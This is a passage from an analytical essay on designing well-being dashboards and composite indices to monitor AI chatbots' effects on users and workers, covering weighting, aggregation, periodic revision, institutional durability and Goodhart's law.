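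This happened, in effect, with the Human Development Index. It gave income, health and education equal weights but measured income on a logarithmic scale, so an extra dollar counted for less in a rich country. Decancq and Lugo calculate that the index therefore valued an extra year of life expectancy at nearly $7,000 per person in Belgium and $300 in Ivory Coast. The economist Martin Ravallion, whom they quote, objected to the assumption that "life is far less valuable in poor countries than in rich ones".

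A monitor can avoid such surprises by fixing its scales before the survey and publishing the trade-off rates in ordinary units, so that readers can judge whether 0.8 hours for a meeting is reasonable. If it later has to change a scale, it can keep the rates constant by multiplying that scale's weight by the ratio of the new range to the old, then rescaling all the weights to sum to 1. After the change to 40 meetings, users' weight for social connection would rise from 0.2 to 0.33.

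### Stated and effective weights

Readers who see that two dimensions have equal weights may expect both to influence the results equally. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, show that they often don't. They measure a dimension's influence by the share of the variance in the index that would disappear, on average, if everyone had the same score in that dimension. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the dimensions are independent of each other, the share is

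share of A = (weight of A × standard deviation of A)² / sum of the same term for all dimensions

Suppose a monitor compares many chatbots on free time and skills with equal weights, and the standard deviations are 0.20 for free time and 0.05 for skills. Free time then accounts for 0.20² / (0.20² + 0.05²) = 94% of the index's variance. This percentage may make the imbalance seem larger than it is because it uses squared deviations, while a typical difference in free time moves the index four times as far as a typical difference in skills. But a chatbot's rank would still depend almost entirely on free time.

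Correlations between dimensions also affect how much each one influences the overall score. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who gives equal weight to professors' publications, teaching and administrative work, after adjusting all three to the same variance. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and publications are unrelated to either, teaching and administration each account for 66% of the variance in the overall score and publications for only 23%, so a professor could reasonably conclude that research had become dispensable. The shares can add up to more than 100% because correlated dimensions overlap.

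In real indices, too, a part's influence can differ from its weight. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the four indicators had weights between 11% and 33%, but all four had about the same influence, because countries that did well on one usually did well on the others. The Sustainable Society Index gave two of its five dimensions the same weight of 2/7, but holding one constant would have reduced the variance of the index's scores by about two thirds, and holding the other constant would have reduced it by about 9%. Changing the weights often can't solve the problem. Paruolo and colleagues tried to match each part's influence to its stated importance in five indices, and four of them would have required negative weights.

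When weights express trade-offs, a monitor should keep the weights people gave and publish the effective weights next to them. It should not adjust the weights until each outcome has the intended influence on the ranking. Giving free time and skills equal influence in the example above would require weights of 0.2 and 0.8, although people said they valued a point of each equally. If all chatbots have nearly the same effect on skills, then skills are little help in choosing between them and should hardly affect the ranking.

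### Adding or multiplying

An index that adds up scores lets a gain in one dimension compensate for a loss in another at a constant rate. The main alternative is the geometric mean, which the Flourishing AI Benchmark uses to make low scores count for more. A weighted geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight before multiplying the results. The Human Development Index switched to the geometric mean in 2010 so that strength in one dimension would compensate less for weakness in another. A stricter rule uses only the lowest score.

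With the average weights, the three methods disagree about the invented example:

| Method | Start of year | End of year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 0.593 | 0.592 | −0.001 |
| Multiplying | 0.588 | 0.591 | +0.003 |
| Lowest score only | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 |

The stricter methods give better results here because free time, which had the lowest score at the start of the year, was the only dimension to improve.

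However, the comparison between adding and multiplying is not quite fair, because the same weights mean different things in the two formulas. If free time and social connection have equal weights, adding lets a gain of 0.01 in one make up for a loss of 0.01 in the other, while multiplying lets a gain of 1% make up for a loss of about 1%. Free time starts at 0.50 and social connection at 0.70, so under multiplication a gain of 0.01 in free time makes up for a loss of about 0.014 in social connection. If the monitor converts the weights so that both formulas imply the same trade-offs at the start of the year, the multiplied index falls by about 0.005. A monitor that switches to multiplying therefore has to recalculate its weights or ask people again.

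Multiplying has another drawback, which Decancq and Lugo call potentially crucial. If someone scores 0 in one dimension, their whole index is 0, however well they do in the others. On the scale above, this would happen to anyone who didn't meet friends in a month. The monitor can avoid this by setting the minimum below any score it expects, but how far below it sets the minimum also affects how heavily a low score counts.

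### Whose judgement decides if someone is better off

Any common set of weights overrides some people's own judgement. Suppose a user gains 0.10 in free time and loses 0.20 in income security. She is better off by 0.03 with users' weights but worse off by 0.009 with the average weights. If nothing else had changed, the monitor would show a decline even though the only person affected preferred the change. This violates what economists call the Pareto principle, which requires an index to rate one life above another for a person who prefers it.

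If the monitor judges each person by their own weights, its comparisons between people can violate the dominance principle, which holds that whoever is better off in every dimension is better off overall. Suppose a user and a displaced worker both have the start-of-year scores in all four dimensions. Their different weights give the user an index of 0.57 and the worker 0.61. If the user scored 0.01 higher in every dimension, her index would be 0.58, still below the worker's.

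A better formula cannot remove the conflict. Decancq and colleagues explain why using two people, each with a curve that joins all the lives that person considers equally good. The two curves cross. Suppose that Anna, a user, values a point of free time five times as much as a point of income security, and Ben, a displaced worker, does the reverse. They are the same in every other dimension.

| | Free time | Income security |
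|---|---|---|
| Anna's life | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ben's life | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| A life Anna considers as good as hers | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| A life Ben considers as good as his | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Anna has more income security and more free time than Ben, so by dominance she is better off. Suppose each of them moves to the alternative life in the table. Anna gives up 0.20 of income security for 0.04 of free time, which by her own weights leaves her as well off as before. Ben gives up 0.05 of income security for 0.25 of free time, which by his own weights also leaves him as well off as before. If the monitor applies each person's own weights, Anna must still be better off than Ben. But Ben now has more of both, so by dominance he is better off than Anna, which contradicts that conclusion.

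Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, proves the general result that an index can satisfy both principles for a wide range of lives only if everyone ranks those lives in the same order. Relying only on judgements that all sets of weights share, as the economist Amartya Sen had suggested, doesn't help, because "Anna has more of everything" is itself such a judgement. Brun and Tungodden (2004), in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice*, likewise find that Sen's approach conflicts with the Pareto principle unless people have identical preferences.

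The conflict affects many real comparisons. In *Non-parametric well-being comparisons*, Decancq and Nys (2018) asked 2,260 Americans to choose repeatedly between their own life and hypothetical lives with different levels of consumption and health, and used the answers to estimate each person's indifference curve. They ranked two people only if their curves did not cross, and could rank only about a fifth of all pairs. When they ignored crossings outside a limited range of lives, they could rank more than half. Some pairs went unranked because the curves' positions were uncertain, but crossings would probably be even more common in a monitor with four dimensions.

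The conflict arises only when a monitor compares people with each other, for example to find who is worst off. A monitor can avoid it by measuring only whether each person or group is better or worse off than before. It can then use the same weights before and after, and someone who gains in every dimension always counts as better off.

For such comparisons, Fleurbaey proposes a compromise that keeps the Pareto principle in full and applies dominance only to some lives. The monitor chooses a reference life and asks each person what multiple of it would be as good as their actual life. Someone who would be just as content with 90% of the reference life in every dimension scores 0.9. If the reference life is the start-of-year average, the user and the worker with identical lives both score 1, as they should. But the scores depend on which reference life is chosen. If it had equal scores in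 every dimension, the two people's scores would again be in the ratio 0.57 to 0.61.

### Publishing no total

A monitor can avoid all these choices by publishing only the dashboard. The Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) takes this approach for Britain. The office updates the full set of measures every year and seven headline measures every quarter. In the invented example, the dashboard alone would give a regulator enough reason to investigate the fall in social connection, but it wouldn't be enough for a city government to decide whether to renew its chatbot contract.

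The monitor may be able to judge the overall result without choosing one set of weights. Decancq and Lugo suggest trying a range of reasonable weights and drawing a conclusion only if they all lead to it. In the example, the three groups' weights give changes in the index from −0.035 to +0.025, so the monitor would have to call the result disputed. But suppose a second chatbot also raised free time by 0.10 and lowered the other dimensions by only 0.01 each. The index would rise by 0.045 with users' weights, 0.012 with others' and 0.001 with workers', so the monitor could report an improvement whichever group's weights it used.

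The drawback is that many comparisons remain unresolved. Decancq and Lugo cite a study of the quality of life in 329 American metropolitan areas. Depending on the weights, 134 areas could rank first and 150 could rank last, including 59 that could do either. ImpactBench's ranking was less sensitive to the weights, but it also changed with them.

Some harms are also better kept out of any total. The UN's High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP (2026) says that violations such as torture and forced disappearances cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics, and wants other safeguards to cover them. A chatbot monitor might similarly report suicides linked to a product separately, so that gains in free time could not offset them in the total.

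### One index for each group

So far, the calculations have used average changes for all affected people. A monitor that surveys the groups separately can also see how each one fared. Suppose it finds the following changes, which are consistent with the averages on the dashboard:

| | Free time | Skills | Social connection | Income security | Index with own weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | +0.20 | −0.08 | −0.06 | 0 | +0.072 |
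| Workers | 0 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.25 | −0.137 |
| Others | 0 | 0 | −0.06 | 0 | −0.024 |

Readers learn far more from this than from the total. Users gained a good deal, workers lost about twice that amount per person, and the rest lost a little. The first table in this discussion instead applied each group's weights to what happened to everyone, which shows how people with those priorities would judge the whole result. Both results are useful, but the monitor has to make clear which one it is showing.

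If the monitor averages the three group indices by population, the total is +0.001, whereas averaging the weights first gave −0.001. The difference is small but changes the sign, and it results from two larger, nearly cancelling effects that an index with common weights leaves out. The free time went to the people who valued it most, which adds 0.017 to the total, but the loss of income security fell on the people who valued that most, which subtracts about 0.015.

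Separate indices reflect each group's priorities without requiring the monitor to decide whether one group is better off than another. But people within a group also disagree. The average user may value free time highly while many individual users would give it up to see more of their friends. Someone who belongs to two groups, such as a translator who loses work to the chatbot and also uses it every day, should be counted in both groups' figures but only once in any total. A city government considering a contract still has to decide how much of the workers' loss the users' gain can justify.

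### Several ethical views

Fleurbaey argues in his 2026 brief that a dashboard needs a companion index for decisions like this one, and that the index should come first. He writes that a list of dimensions without a theory behind it wins agreement only because it includes everything anyone wants. The theory should determine which statistics belong on the dashboard.

In the example, the total of +0.001 would come with a breakdown by dimension. Free time contributed +0.050, skills −0.008, social connection −0.016 and income security −0.025. Readers could see that a large benefit and several losses nearly cancelled out. Fleurbaey also suggests breaking the total down by subgroup and splitting it into average well-being and inequality.

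Fleurbaey would give each reasonable ethical view its own index, and rules out only those that are inconsistent or rest on abhorrent principles such as racism. He names four schools, which would judge the chatbot differently:

- Utilitarians would add up everyone's subjective well-being, commonly measured by life satisfaction. The monitor would need only one additional survey question. But people may change how they use the scale. Fleurbaey cites research by Claudia Senik and Alberto Prati in which people said their lives had improved, although their satisfaction scores had stayed flat.
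- Egalitarians would look at the lives of the worst-off, and prioritarians would give them extra but not absolute weight. Both can use people's own weights for the dimensions.
- Meritocrats care about opportunities, so they would compare groups with the same background, such as people whose parents had little education, and disregard inequality within each group.
- Libertarians would ask how much people keep of what they earn on the market. A simple version divides disposable income by market income.

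The libertarian measure gives a strange result here. Suppose a translator earned $40,000 and kept $32,000 after tax, a ratio of 0.8. After the chatbot's release she earns $20,000 and, thanks to benefits, has $22,000 to spend. Her ratio rises to 1.1, so the index would record the loss of half her earnings as a gain. The measure makes some sense for judging how governments treat people, but not for judging a product. Fleurbaey's list would therefore need adapting before anyone could use it to monitor AI systems.

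Publishing several indices also lets a developer advertise whichever one makes its product look best. The monitor can limit this by always publishing the same indices together, but it can't stop a company from quoting selectively. Somebody still has to decide which views are reasonable. Even so, readers would know which ethical view each number is based on, which they can't tell from a single index with average weights.

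### Priority to the worst-off

The prioritarian index is the most useful of the four for the example because it takes account of how unevenly the chatbot's effects fall. Fleurbaey's formula is

W = (average of u^(1−ρ))^(1/(1−ρ))

where u is a person's well-being and ρ (rho) sets how much priority the worse-off get. W is the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it. At ρ = 0, it is the ordinary average. At ρ = 1, where the formula itself does not work, it becomes the geometric mean. As ρ grows without limit, W approaches the well-being of the worst-off person.

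The monitor can compare the groups using the reference-life method. Suppose everyone began the year with the average scores, so all three groups started at 1. By their own weights, users end the year at 1.13, workers at 0.78 and others at 0.96.

| Priority to the worse-off | W at end of year (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| None (ρ = 0) | 1.007 |
| Some (ρ = 1) | 0.997 |
| More (ρ = 2) | 0.986 |
| Absolute | 0.775 |

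Even moderate priority turns the small gain into a loss. Absolute priority seems too strict, because the result would be the same if users had gained ten times as much. If it were applied to individuals rather than groups, almost any widely used product would count as harmful, since somebody would probably end up very badly off.

The monitor could express the same idea in money by using equivalent income, which adjusts a person's income for shortfalls from a normal, good level in the rest of their life. A translator who earns $40,000 but would accept an income of $34,000 to have her evenings with friends back has an equivalent income of $34,000. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2012) point out that this approach respects people's preferences and can still give some priority to the worse-off. It may be easier to explain than multiples of a reference life, though it requires deciding what counts as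 normal.

Giving priority to the worst-off does not necessarily protect the people a product harms. In the example, the workers who lost most also ended up worst off, but only because everyone started from the same position. If the displaced workers had been well-paid lawyers and the main beneficiaries lonely pensioners, a prioritarian index might have risen. A regulator looking for harm should watch the separate group indices, where a fall of 0.137 would justify an inquiry whatever happened to the total. For contracts or fines, the monitor could publish W for several values of ρ, but the officials in charge would have to commit to one value of ρ before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could get either answer in this example by setting ρ to 0 or 1.

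## Can regular changes to weights and indicators keep up with new trade-offs?

A survey of weights records what people valued when they answered it. If a chatbot then gives them more free time but fewer evenings with friends, they may change how much they value each, and the chatbot's next version may bring a trade-off that the survey didn't cover. The people who run the dashboard therefore have to revise its weights and indicators from time to time. But every revision makes it harder to tell whether people's lives have changed or only how the dashboard measures them.

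### Three kinds of revision

Updating the weights can keep the dashboard in line with people's priorities, as long as it already measures the things they care about. If users now have plenty of free time but hardly see their friends, a new survey can show whether they still value another free hour as much.

New indicators are necessary when a statistic no longer measures the dimension it was chosen for. Suppose a monitor judges office workers' skills by the quality of their reports. Once they start using a chatbot, their reports may improve while they forget how to write one alone. A higher weight for skills would make the index count this false improvement more heavily. The monitor needs a test that people take without help.

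An indicator can also stop being useful because almost everyone does well on it. This was one reason the UN Development Programme (UNDP) dropped adult literacy from its Human Development Index in 2010. Literacy rates had risen so far that they no longer distinguished a large group of countries from one another, according to UNDP's *Report of the United Nations Development Programme on statistics of human development* (2010).

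A new dimension is necessary when AI affects a part of life that the dashboard leaves out. For example, people who let a chatbot choose their purchases and answer their messages might lose control over their own affairs without any change in the invented dashboard's four dimensions. This kind of gap is the hardest to close because somebody has to notice it first.

### How long a revision takes

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, GPT-5 in August and GPT-5.1 in November. Reviews of well-being statistics are much slower. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) introduced its measures in 2011 and began its first full review in October 2022. Its public survey for that review ended on 23 October, about five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The revised measures, published in July 2023, include people's satisfaction with their skills and with how they use their time, but nothing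 about AI.

The review added 22 measures, removed six and replaced one, which raised the total from 44 to 60. Eight of the 60 had no data yet. From the start, the review ruled out changing the ten areas of life that the measures belong to, because early research had found that they still represented well-being in Britain. The 2010 revision of the Human Development Index took even longer, with 34 consultations between September 2008 and June 2010.

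Most of this time went into consulting and deciding, since the British public survey took only twelve days. A monitor could ask for new weights every few months, but it would gain little. People don't change their priorities whenever a developer updates a model, and small shifts in the average weights may be due to chance. If a dimension's average weight has a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, as in the earlier example with 1,000 respondents, the difference between two such surveys has a margin of about 0.9 points.

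Updating the scores is more urgent than updating the weights, but it also has drawbacks. Heys (2026), in *How the ONS is streamlining its approach to national well-being*, explains why the ONS stopped updating its whole dashboard every quarter. If only 30 of the 60 measures had new data, nobody could predict whether the other 30 would later move in the same direction. The ONS now updates seven headline measures quarterly, but these are only rough signals for their areas and don't include loneliness.

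The need for frequent data can also lead a dashboard to drop good indicators. The office dropped an established scale of mental well-being because its source didn't measure it often enough (What Works Centre for Wellbeing, 2023). A dashboard monitoring AI systems could keep such a scale in its annual update and use a few simpler questions in the quarterly one.

### How new weights can hide a loss

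Suppose that people in the invented example miss their friends more by the end of the year. The average weight of social connection rises from 0.26 to 0.34, and that of free time falls from 0.33 to 0.25. The weights of skills and income security stay at 0.20 and 0.21. The scores for the four dimensions change in the same way as before.

| | Index with start-of-year scores | Index with end-of-year scores | Change |
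|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 0.593 | 0.592 | −0.001 |
| New weights | 0.609 | 0.595 | −0.014 |

A monitor that uses each year's own weights will publish 0.593 and then 0.595, an apparent rise of 0.002. But the index falls by 0.001 if the old weights are used for both years, and by 0.014 if the new weights are used for both.

The rise comes from moving 0.08 of the weight from free time to social connection. Social connection has dropped to 0.64, but that is still higher than free time at 0.60, so the move adds 0.08 × (0.64 − 0.60) = 0.003 to the index. In general,

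published change = change with the old weights + effect of the new weights on the latest scores

which here gives −0.001 + 0.003 = 0.002. People care more about their friends because they see less of them, and the index goes up as a result.

Average weights can also change without anyone changing their mind. If two thirds of the "others" group start using the chatbot and adopt typical users' weights, the new averages reflect new opinions. But suppose instead that each group keeps its weights and the monitor's next survey covers a different population, with 70% users, 20% displaced workers and 10% others. The average weight of free time still rises from 0.33 to 0.39, and applying the new averages to the original changes in scores turns the index's fall of 0.001 into a rise of 0.008. The monitor should therefore also calculate the new averages with the old group sizes, to see how much of the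 shift comes from changed opinions.

### Keeping the years comparable

The simplest remedy is to publish both rows of the table. Statisticians do something similar with prices when they compare the cost of last year's shopping basket with the cost of this year's. If both rows show a fall, as they do here, the monitor can report a fall. If one shows a rise and the other a fall, the monitor should report that the result depends on whether it is based on people's old priorities or their new ones.

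To compare results over longer periods, the monitor can recalculate all earlier years with the latest weights and methods, as UNDP does for the Human Development Index. UNDP's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the difference between a country's values in two editions reflects revised data and new methods as well as real change, and advises readers to use only the recalculated series in the latest report.

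Adding up yearly changes, each calculated with its own year's weights, is not a substitute for comparing years with the same weights. Suppose free time rises by 0.10 in a year when its weight is 0.33, which adds 0.033 to the index. The next year it falls by 0.10, but its weight is now 0.25, so the index loses only 0.025. Free time is back where it started, yet the index is 0.008 higher. Recalculating both years with the same weights removes this error but changes past results. In the earlier example, last year's fall grows from 0.001 to 0.014. The monitor should therefore keep every earlier version available, especially if a contract or fine is based on one.

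When a monitor replaces an indicator, it should measure the old and new ones side by side for at least a year. Suppose it replaces the number of meetings with friends with the share of people who have someone to confide in, and in the same year the old indicator scores 0.64 and the new one 0.71. Without the overlap, readers would mistake the extra 0.07 for an improvement. With it, the monitor can compare each indicator only with its own earlier values. It could also subtract 0.07 from the new series to join it to the old one, but this assumes the gap would have been the same every year. A longer overlap would test that assumption. The monitor also has to ask people for weights again, because a point on the new scale is not worth the same to them as a point on the old one.

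A new dimension usually has no earlier data with which to recalculate the index. If the monitor gives control over one's own affairs a weight of 0.15, reduces the other weights in proportion, and finds a score of 0.80, the index rises from 0.592 to 0.623 even though well-being has not changed. The monitor should therefore show a new dimension on the dashboard first and add it to the index only after measuring it twice.

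### What past revisions changed

The OECD has kept 11 dimensions in the Better Life Index since 2011, but has changed many of the indicators used to measure them. The table compares three editions, and the information on the first two comes from Balestra and colleagues.

| Dimension | 2011 | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | employment; long-term unemployment | the same, plus job security and earnings | employment; gender wage gap; long hours in paid work |
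| Work-life balance | very long hours; time for leisure and personal care; employment of mothers of school-age children | very long hours; time for leisure and personal care | time off; gender gap in total hours worked |
| Health | life expectancy; self-reported health | the same | life expectancy; deaths from suicide, alcohol and drugs |
| Education | attainment; students' reading skills | attainment; students' skills; years in education | mathematics score of 15-year-olds; students with low skills |
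| Social connections | quality of support network | the same | social interactions; lack of social support |
| Safety | homicides; assaults | homicides; feeling safe walking alone at night | homicides; gender gap in feeling safe |

Some of these changes altered the weights of indicators even when users kept their ratings the same. With all dimensions rated equally, the employment rate had a weight of 1/22 in 2011, when it was one of two indicators for jobs. Its weight fell to 1/44 in 2017, when there were four, and rose to 1/33 in 2025, when there were three. The indicator for long working hours moved from work-life balance to jobs, so a user who cares greatly about work-life balance and little about jobs now gives long hours less weight than before.

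Such changes are one reason the OECD warns that "Different versions of the Better Life Index are not comparable". Balestra and colleagues at the OECD ran into a similar problem when they studied whether conditions in a country affect the weights its residents choose. They used only the responses from 2014 because the way the index puts indicators on one scale rules out comparing its dimensions over time.

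The 2010 revision of the Human Development Index had a larger hidden effect. UNDP kept the equal weights for health, education and income but changed most of the indicators, the ends of the scales and the formula, which now multiplied the three scores instead of adding them. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated how much extra income would offset the loss of one year of life expectancy in the index. The switch to multiplying lowered this amount in all but eight of 169 countries. Under the new formula, the amount was 51 cents per person a year in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries.

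The reason is that when scores are multiplied, trade-offs depend on percentage changes in them. Zimbabwe's average income was barely above the scale's minimum of $163, so its income score was close to zero and a few extra cents of income raised the score by a large percentage. Ravallion doubted that UNDP had adequately considered which trade-offs were acceptable, despite its consultations.

Other critics complained that the new formula made Africa look worse. Rodríguez (2010), then UNDP's head of research on human development, replied in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* that a method should be judged by whether it makes sense, not by whom it favours. That is a good rule for choosing between formulas, but it doesn't answer Ravallion, because whether the method makes sense depends partly on whether 51 cents is a sensible price for a year of life.

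New indicators can also reduce coverage. When UNDP replaced literacy with average years of schooling, nine countries dropped out of the index solely because they lacked data on schooling. An AI monitor might similarly adopt a better skills test that exists only in English, and stop measuring everyone who uses the chatbot in another language.

### When people stop valuing what they have lost

So far, we have assumed that the new weights reliably record what people want. But people may come to care less about something they have lost, which philosophers call an adaptive preference. They may also come to care more about it because it has become scarce, as in the example above.

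The same loss of social connection then leads to different results. In the table's hypothetical cases, the weights of free time and social connection shift by 0.08 in either direction, and everything else stays the same.

| People's reaction | New weight of free time | New weight of social connection | Change with old weights | Change with new weights | Published change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
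| They miss their friends more | 0.25 | 0.34 | −0.001 | −0.014 | +0.002 |
| They get used to the loss | 0.41 | 0.18 | −0.001 | +0.012 | −0.004 |

If people get used to the loss, the year counts as an improvement under their new weights. In both cases, the published index moves in the opposite direction from the comparison that uses the new weights.

The OECD's data contain signs of both reactions. Users who were more satisfied with a dimension gave it more weight for nine of the 11 dimensions, all except income and the environment. Even for income, Balestra and colleagues found a group of about 12% of users, more often young men, who clearly gave it more weight the more satisfied they were with it. Users gave more weight to income, community and work-life balance in countries that did worse on them, but more weight to civic engagement in countries that did better. For the other seven dimensions,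 a country's performance made no clear difference to the weight.

The individual differences were small. According to the estimates of Balestra and colleagues, a user who rates their satisfaction with community at 3 out of 10 and with the other 10 dimensions at 7 would give community a weight of roughly 8.5%, compared with 9.1% for a user who rates all 11 dimensions at 7. If adaptation were no stronger than this, it would hardly affect the index. However, the data come from different people at one time, so they don't show what happens to a person's weights after a loss.

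A monitor could find out by asking the same people for their weights every year, including some who don't yet have the chatbot, for example during a staggered roll-out. If people with the chatbot came to value friendship less, the chatbot probably changed their priorities. They may have adapted to a loss or learned from experience that they enjoy being alone. The withdrawal trial suggested earlier, which asks for weights before and after, could help distinguish these explanations. If participants see more of their friends again and soon value friendship as much as before, adaptation is the more likely explanation.

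Surveys of the same people would still miss a change between generations. Pupils who grow up with AI tutors may never learn to write unaided and never miss it, so the weight on that skill could fall without anyone changing their preferences. To show such a loss, the monitor would have to keep publishing the index with its original weights for decades. Those weights shouldn't overrule people's current ones, because people also change their minds for good reasons. But if the index falls with the original weights and rises with the current ones, a citizens' panel should investigate why before anyone calls the result progress.

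### Whether a monitor would last long enough

A series that runs for decades needs an institution that lasts as long, but even a legal duty to report can be repealed within a few years, as happened in New Zealand. The *Public Finance (Wellbeing) Amendment Act 2020* required the government to explain how well-being objectives guided its budgets. It also required the Treasury to report on the state of well-being before the end of 2022 and then at least every four years, using indicators the Treasury chose itself. The Treasury published the first report, *Te Tai Waiora*, in 2022. A second would have been due by the end of 2026, but the *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026* repealed the reporting duty on 1 July, six years after it took effect.

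In *Public Finance Amendment Bill* (2025), the New Zealand Treasury says the repeal would reduce the number of long-term reports the department has to write and give governments more freedom in setting out their priorities. In the New Zealand National Party's *Fiscal responsibility and disclosure beefed up* (2026), finance minister Nicola Willis argues that a strong economy and better public services are what advance well-being, and that the Treasury should stick to economic and fiscal advice, "not hazy feel-good ideas".

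The government consulted only the public service and two offices of Parliament. The Treasury's own review panel found this inadequate because such reports are meant to provide accountability to the public. The coalition behind the repeal fell just short of a majority in November's election, according to CNA's *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls just short of majority* (2026), and a different government could bring the duty back. The Treasury may also publish well-being indicators voluntarily. But a gap in the data would remain, because nobody can go back and survey people about 2026.

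Britain's programme began in 2010 and has survived several changes of government. Being run by a statistics office rather than a finance ministry may have helped, though two countries are too few to be sure. But the ONS paused updates in 2020 because of the pandemic and did not resume regular publication until August 2022, so the dashboard was out of date when people's lives were changing fastest. A monitor for AI would be more exposed than either country's programme, because the companies it monitors would be among its critics. A law should therefore guarantee its funding for several years at a time and require it to keep collecting data during a crisis, even if it has to postpone the analysis.

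### A possible revision rule

The following timetable would let a monitor respond to new products without changing its methods at every release.

| When | What the monitor does |
|---|---|
| Every quarter | Updates a few indicators that it can measure quickly in all groups |
| Every year | Updates all indicators, asks people for their weights, and publishes the change in the index with old and new weights |
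| Every two years | Decides on new weights, indicators and dimensions, and recalculates earlier years |
| At any time | Adds an indicator or dimension to the dashboard, without any weight in the index |

Reviewing the weights and indicators every two years is a compromise. The British review took nine months, so a yearly review would leave little time to use the results, while a ten-year gap would span dozens of AI models. The monitor's operators should adopt new weights only if they differ from the old ones by more than the margin of error. They should announce all changes before collecting the data the changes will apply to, so that nobody can choose a revision for its effect on the result.

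The last row is the emergency route. Suppose a developer gives its chatbot the power to spend users' money, and a few weeks later 5% of people in the quarterly survey mention purchases they didn't want. The monitor could immediately start asking everyone about control over spending, and decide at the next regular review whether to give it a weight. Between reviews it should be able to add things but not remove them or change their weights, because an unnecessary addition only makes the survey a few questions longer, while a hasty removal could hide a harm. The ONS, by contrast, changes single measures between reviews in response to research recommendations or changes to a source. That is reasonable for national statistics, but riskier when a company's contract may depend on the outcome. If a source disappears, an AI monitor should show a gap in its published results until the next review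 instead of quietly filling it with something else.

Developers should have no vote in these decisions, since they would benefit from definitions that suit their products. A statistics office could make them together with a citizens' panel, whose members would serve for longer than one review. Developers should be able to give evidence, but only in public, because they know things the panel doesn't, such as which features they are about to release.

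The dispute over the Human Development Index suggests that, before deciding on a proposal, the panel should see what it implies in ordinary units, such as how many hours of free time would make up for one meeting with a friend. The panel should see how the proposal would change particular chatbots' results only after it has decided.

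## Why would a published index reward developers for improving the numbers alone?

If a city renews its chatbot contract only when the chatbot's index rises, the developer profits from a higher index whether or not anyone's life has improved. The developer may also find the index easier to raise than people's well-being. Even without such a contract, a good score may attract customers.

The economist Charles Goodhart met a similar problem in British monetary policy. According to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018), research he published with a colleague in 1970 suggested a fairly stable relationship between the amount of money in the economy and later changes in output and prices. In 1971 the authorities adopted a new approach to managing money, which *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) calls "troublesome and at times unhappy" in practice. By 1975 Goodhart had concluded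 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it "for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Donald Campbell, a psychologist who studied social programmes, described two effects, now known as Campbell's law. The more decisions depend on a social indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. For a chatbot, this would mean that survey figures on users' loneliness became less accurate and that the developer designed the product around the survey questions, possibly making the chatbot worse than if nobody had measured loneliness.

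### Four ways an indicator can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, only one of which involves someone whose goals conflict with the monitor's.

The regressional variant of Goodhart's law comes from chance. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the best score for social connection. That score probably reflects both quality and luck. If chance accounts for half of the variance in the scores, a version that scores 0.10 above average typically has a true advantage of only 0.05. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that over-optimizing a measure can be either useless or harmful, depending on how common very large errors are.

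In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds under ordinary conditions breaks down at the extremes. Suppose that among people with jobs, those with more free time are happier, so the dashboard counts free hours as a sign of well-being. Someone with 50 free hours a week may have lost their job to a chatbot and be less happy as a result. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says that such changes can be sharp and come with little warning.

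The causal variant arises when someone tries to improve an outcome by raising a measure that is merely correlated with it. People who often meet friends may also tend to have someone to confide in, which makes the number of meetings a reasonable indicator of whether people have a confidant. If a well-meaning city has its chatbot fill residents' calendars with group lunches, the number of meetings will rise, but people may have no more confidants than before.

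In the adversarial variant, someone exploits the measure for their own ends. A developer that knows when the survey takes place could have its app prompt users to call their friends that week, then go back to competing for their time in the evenings the week after.

### Rewarding only part of the work

Even an accurate indicator can do harm if it covers only part of what matters. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. *Teacher Incentives* (2010) reports that in a Kenyan experiment, scores rose on the exams that determined teachers' rewards but not on unrelated ones.

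In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and more effort on one can make effort on another more costly. If the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, the best reward is

reward for a measured unit = value of that unit − (unmeasured units lost × value of each)

Suppose the dashboard measures free time but not people's control over their own affairs. If an extra unit of free time is worth 10, a unit of control is worth 12, and producing the free time reduces control by half a unit, the reward per unit of free time should be 10 − 0.5 × 12 = 4. If it reduces control by a whole unit, the same calculation gives −2, and the city should not reward free time at all. If improving one makes it easier to improve the other, the reward should be higher than 10.

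Their starkest example is a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. On a fixed fee, the builder is willing to work a certain number of hours and divide them as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, would lead the builder to spend all of those hours on speed, so the fixed fee is better. This result depends on the builder not caring how the hours are divided. A developer would probably respond more gradually, but a city should still attach weaker rewards to an index that leaves out something important.

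Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured tasks to some workers and hard-to-measure tasks to others. That would help little here, because a single conversation with a chatbot can affect a user's free time, skills and friendships.

### What happens to the things an index leaves out

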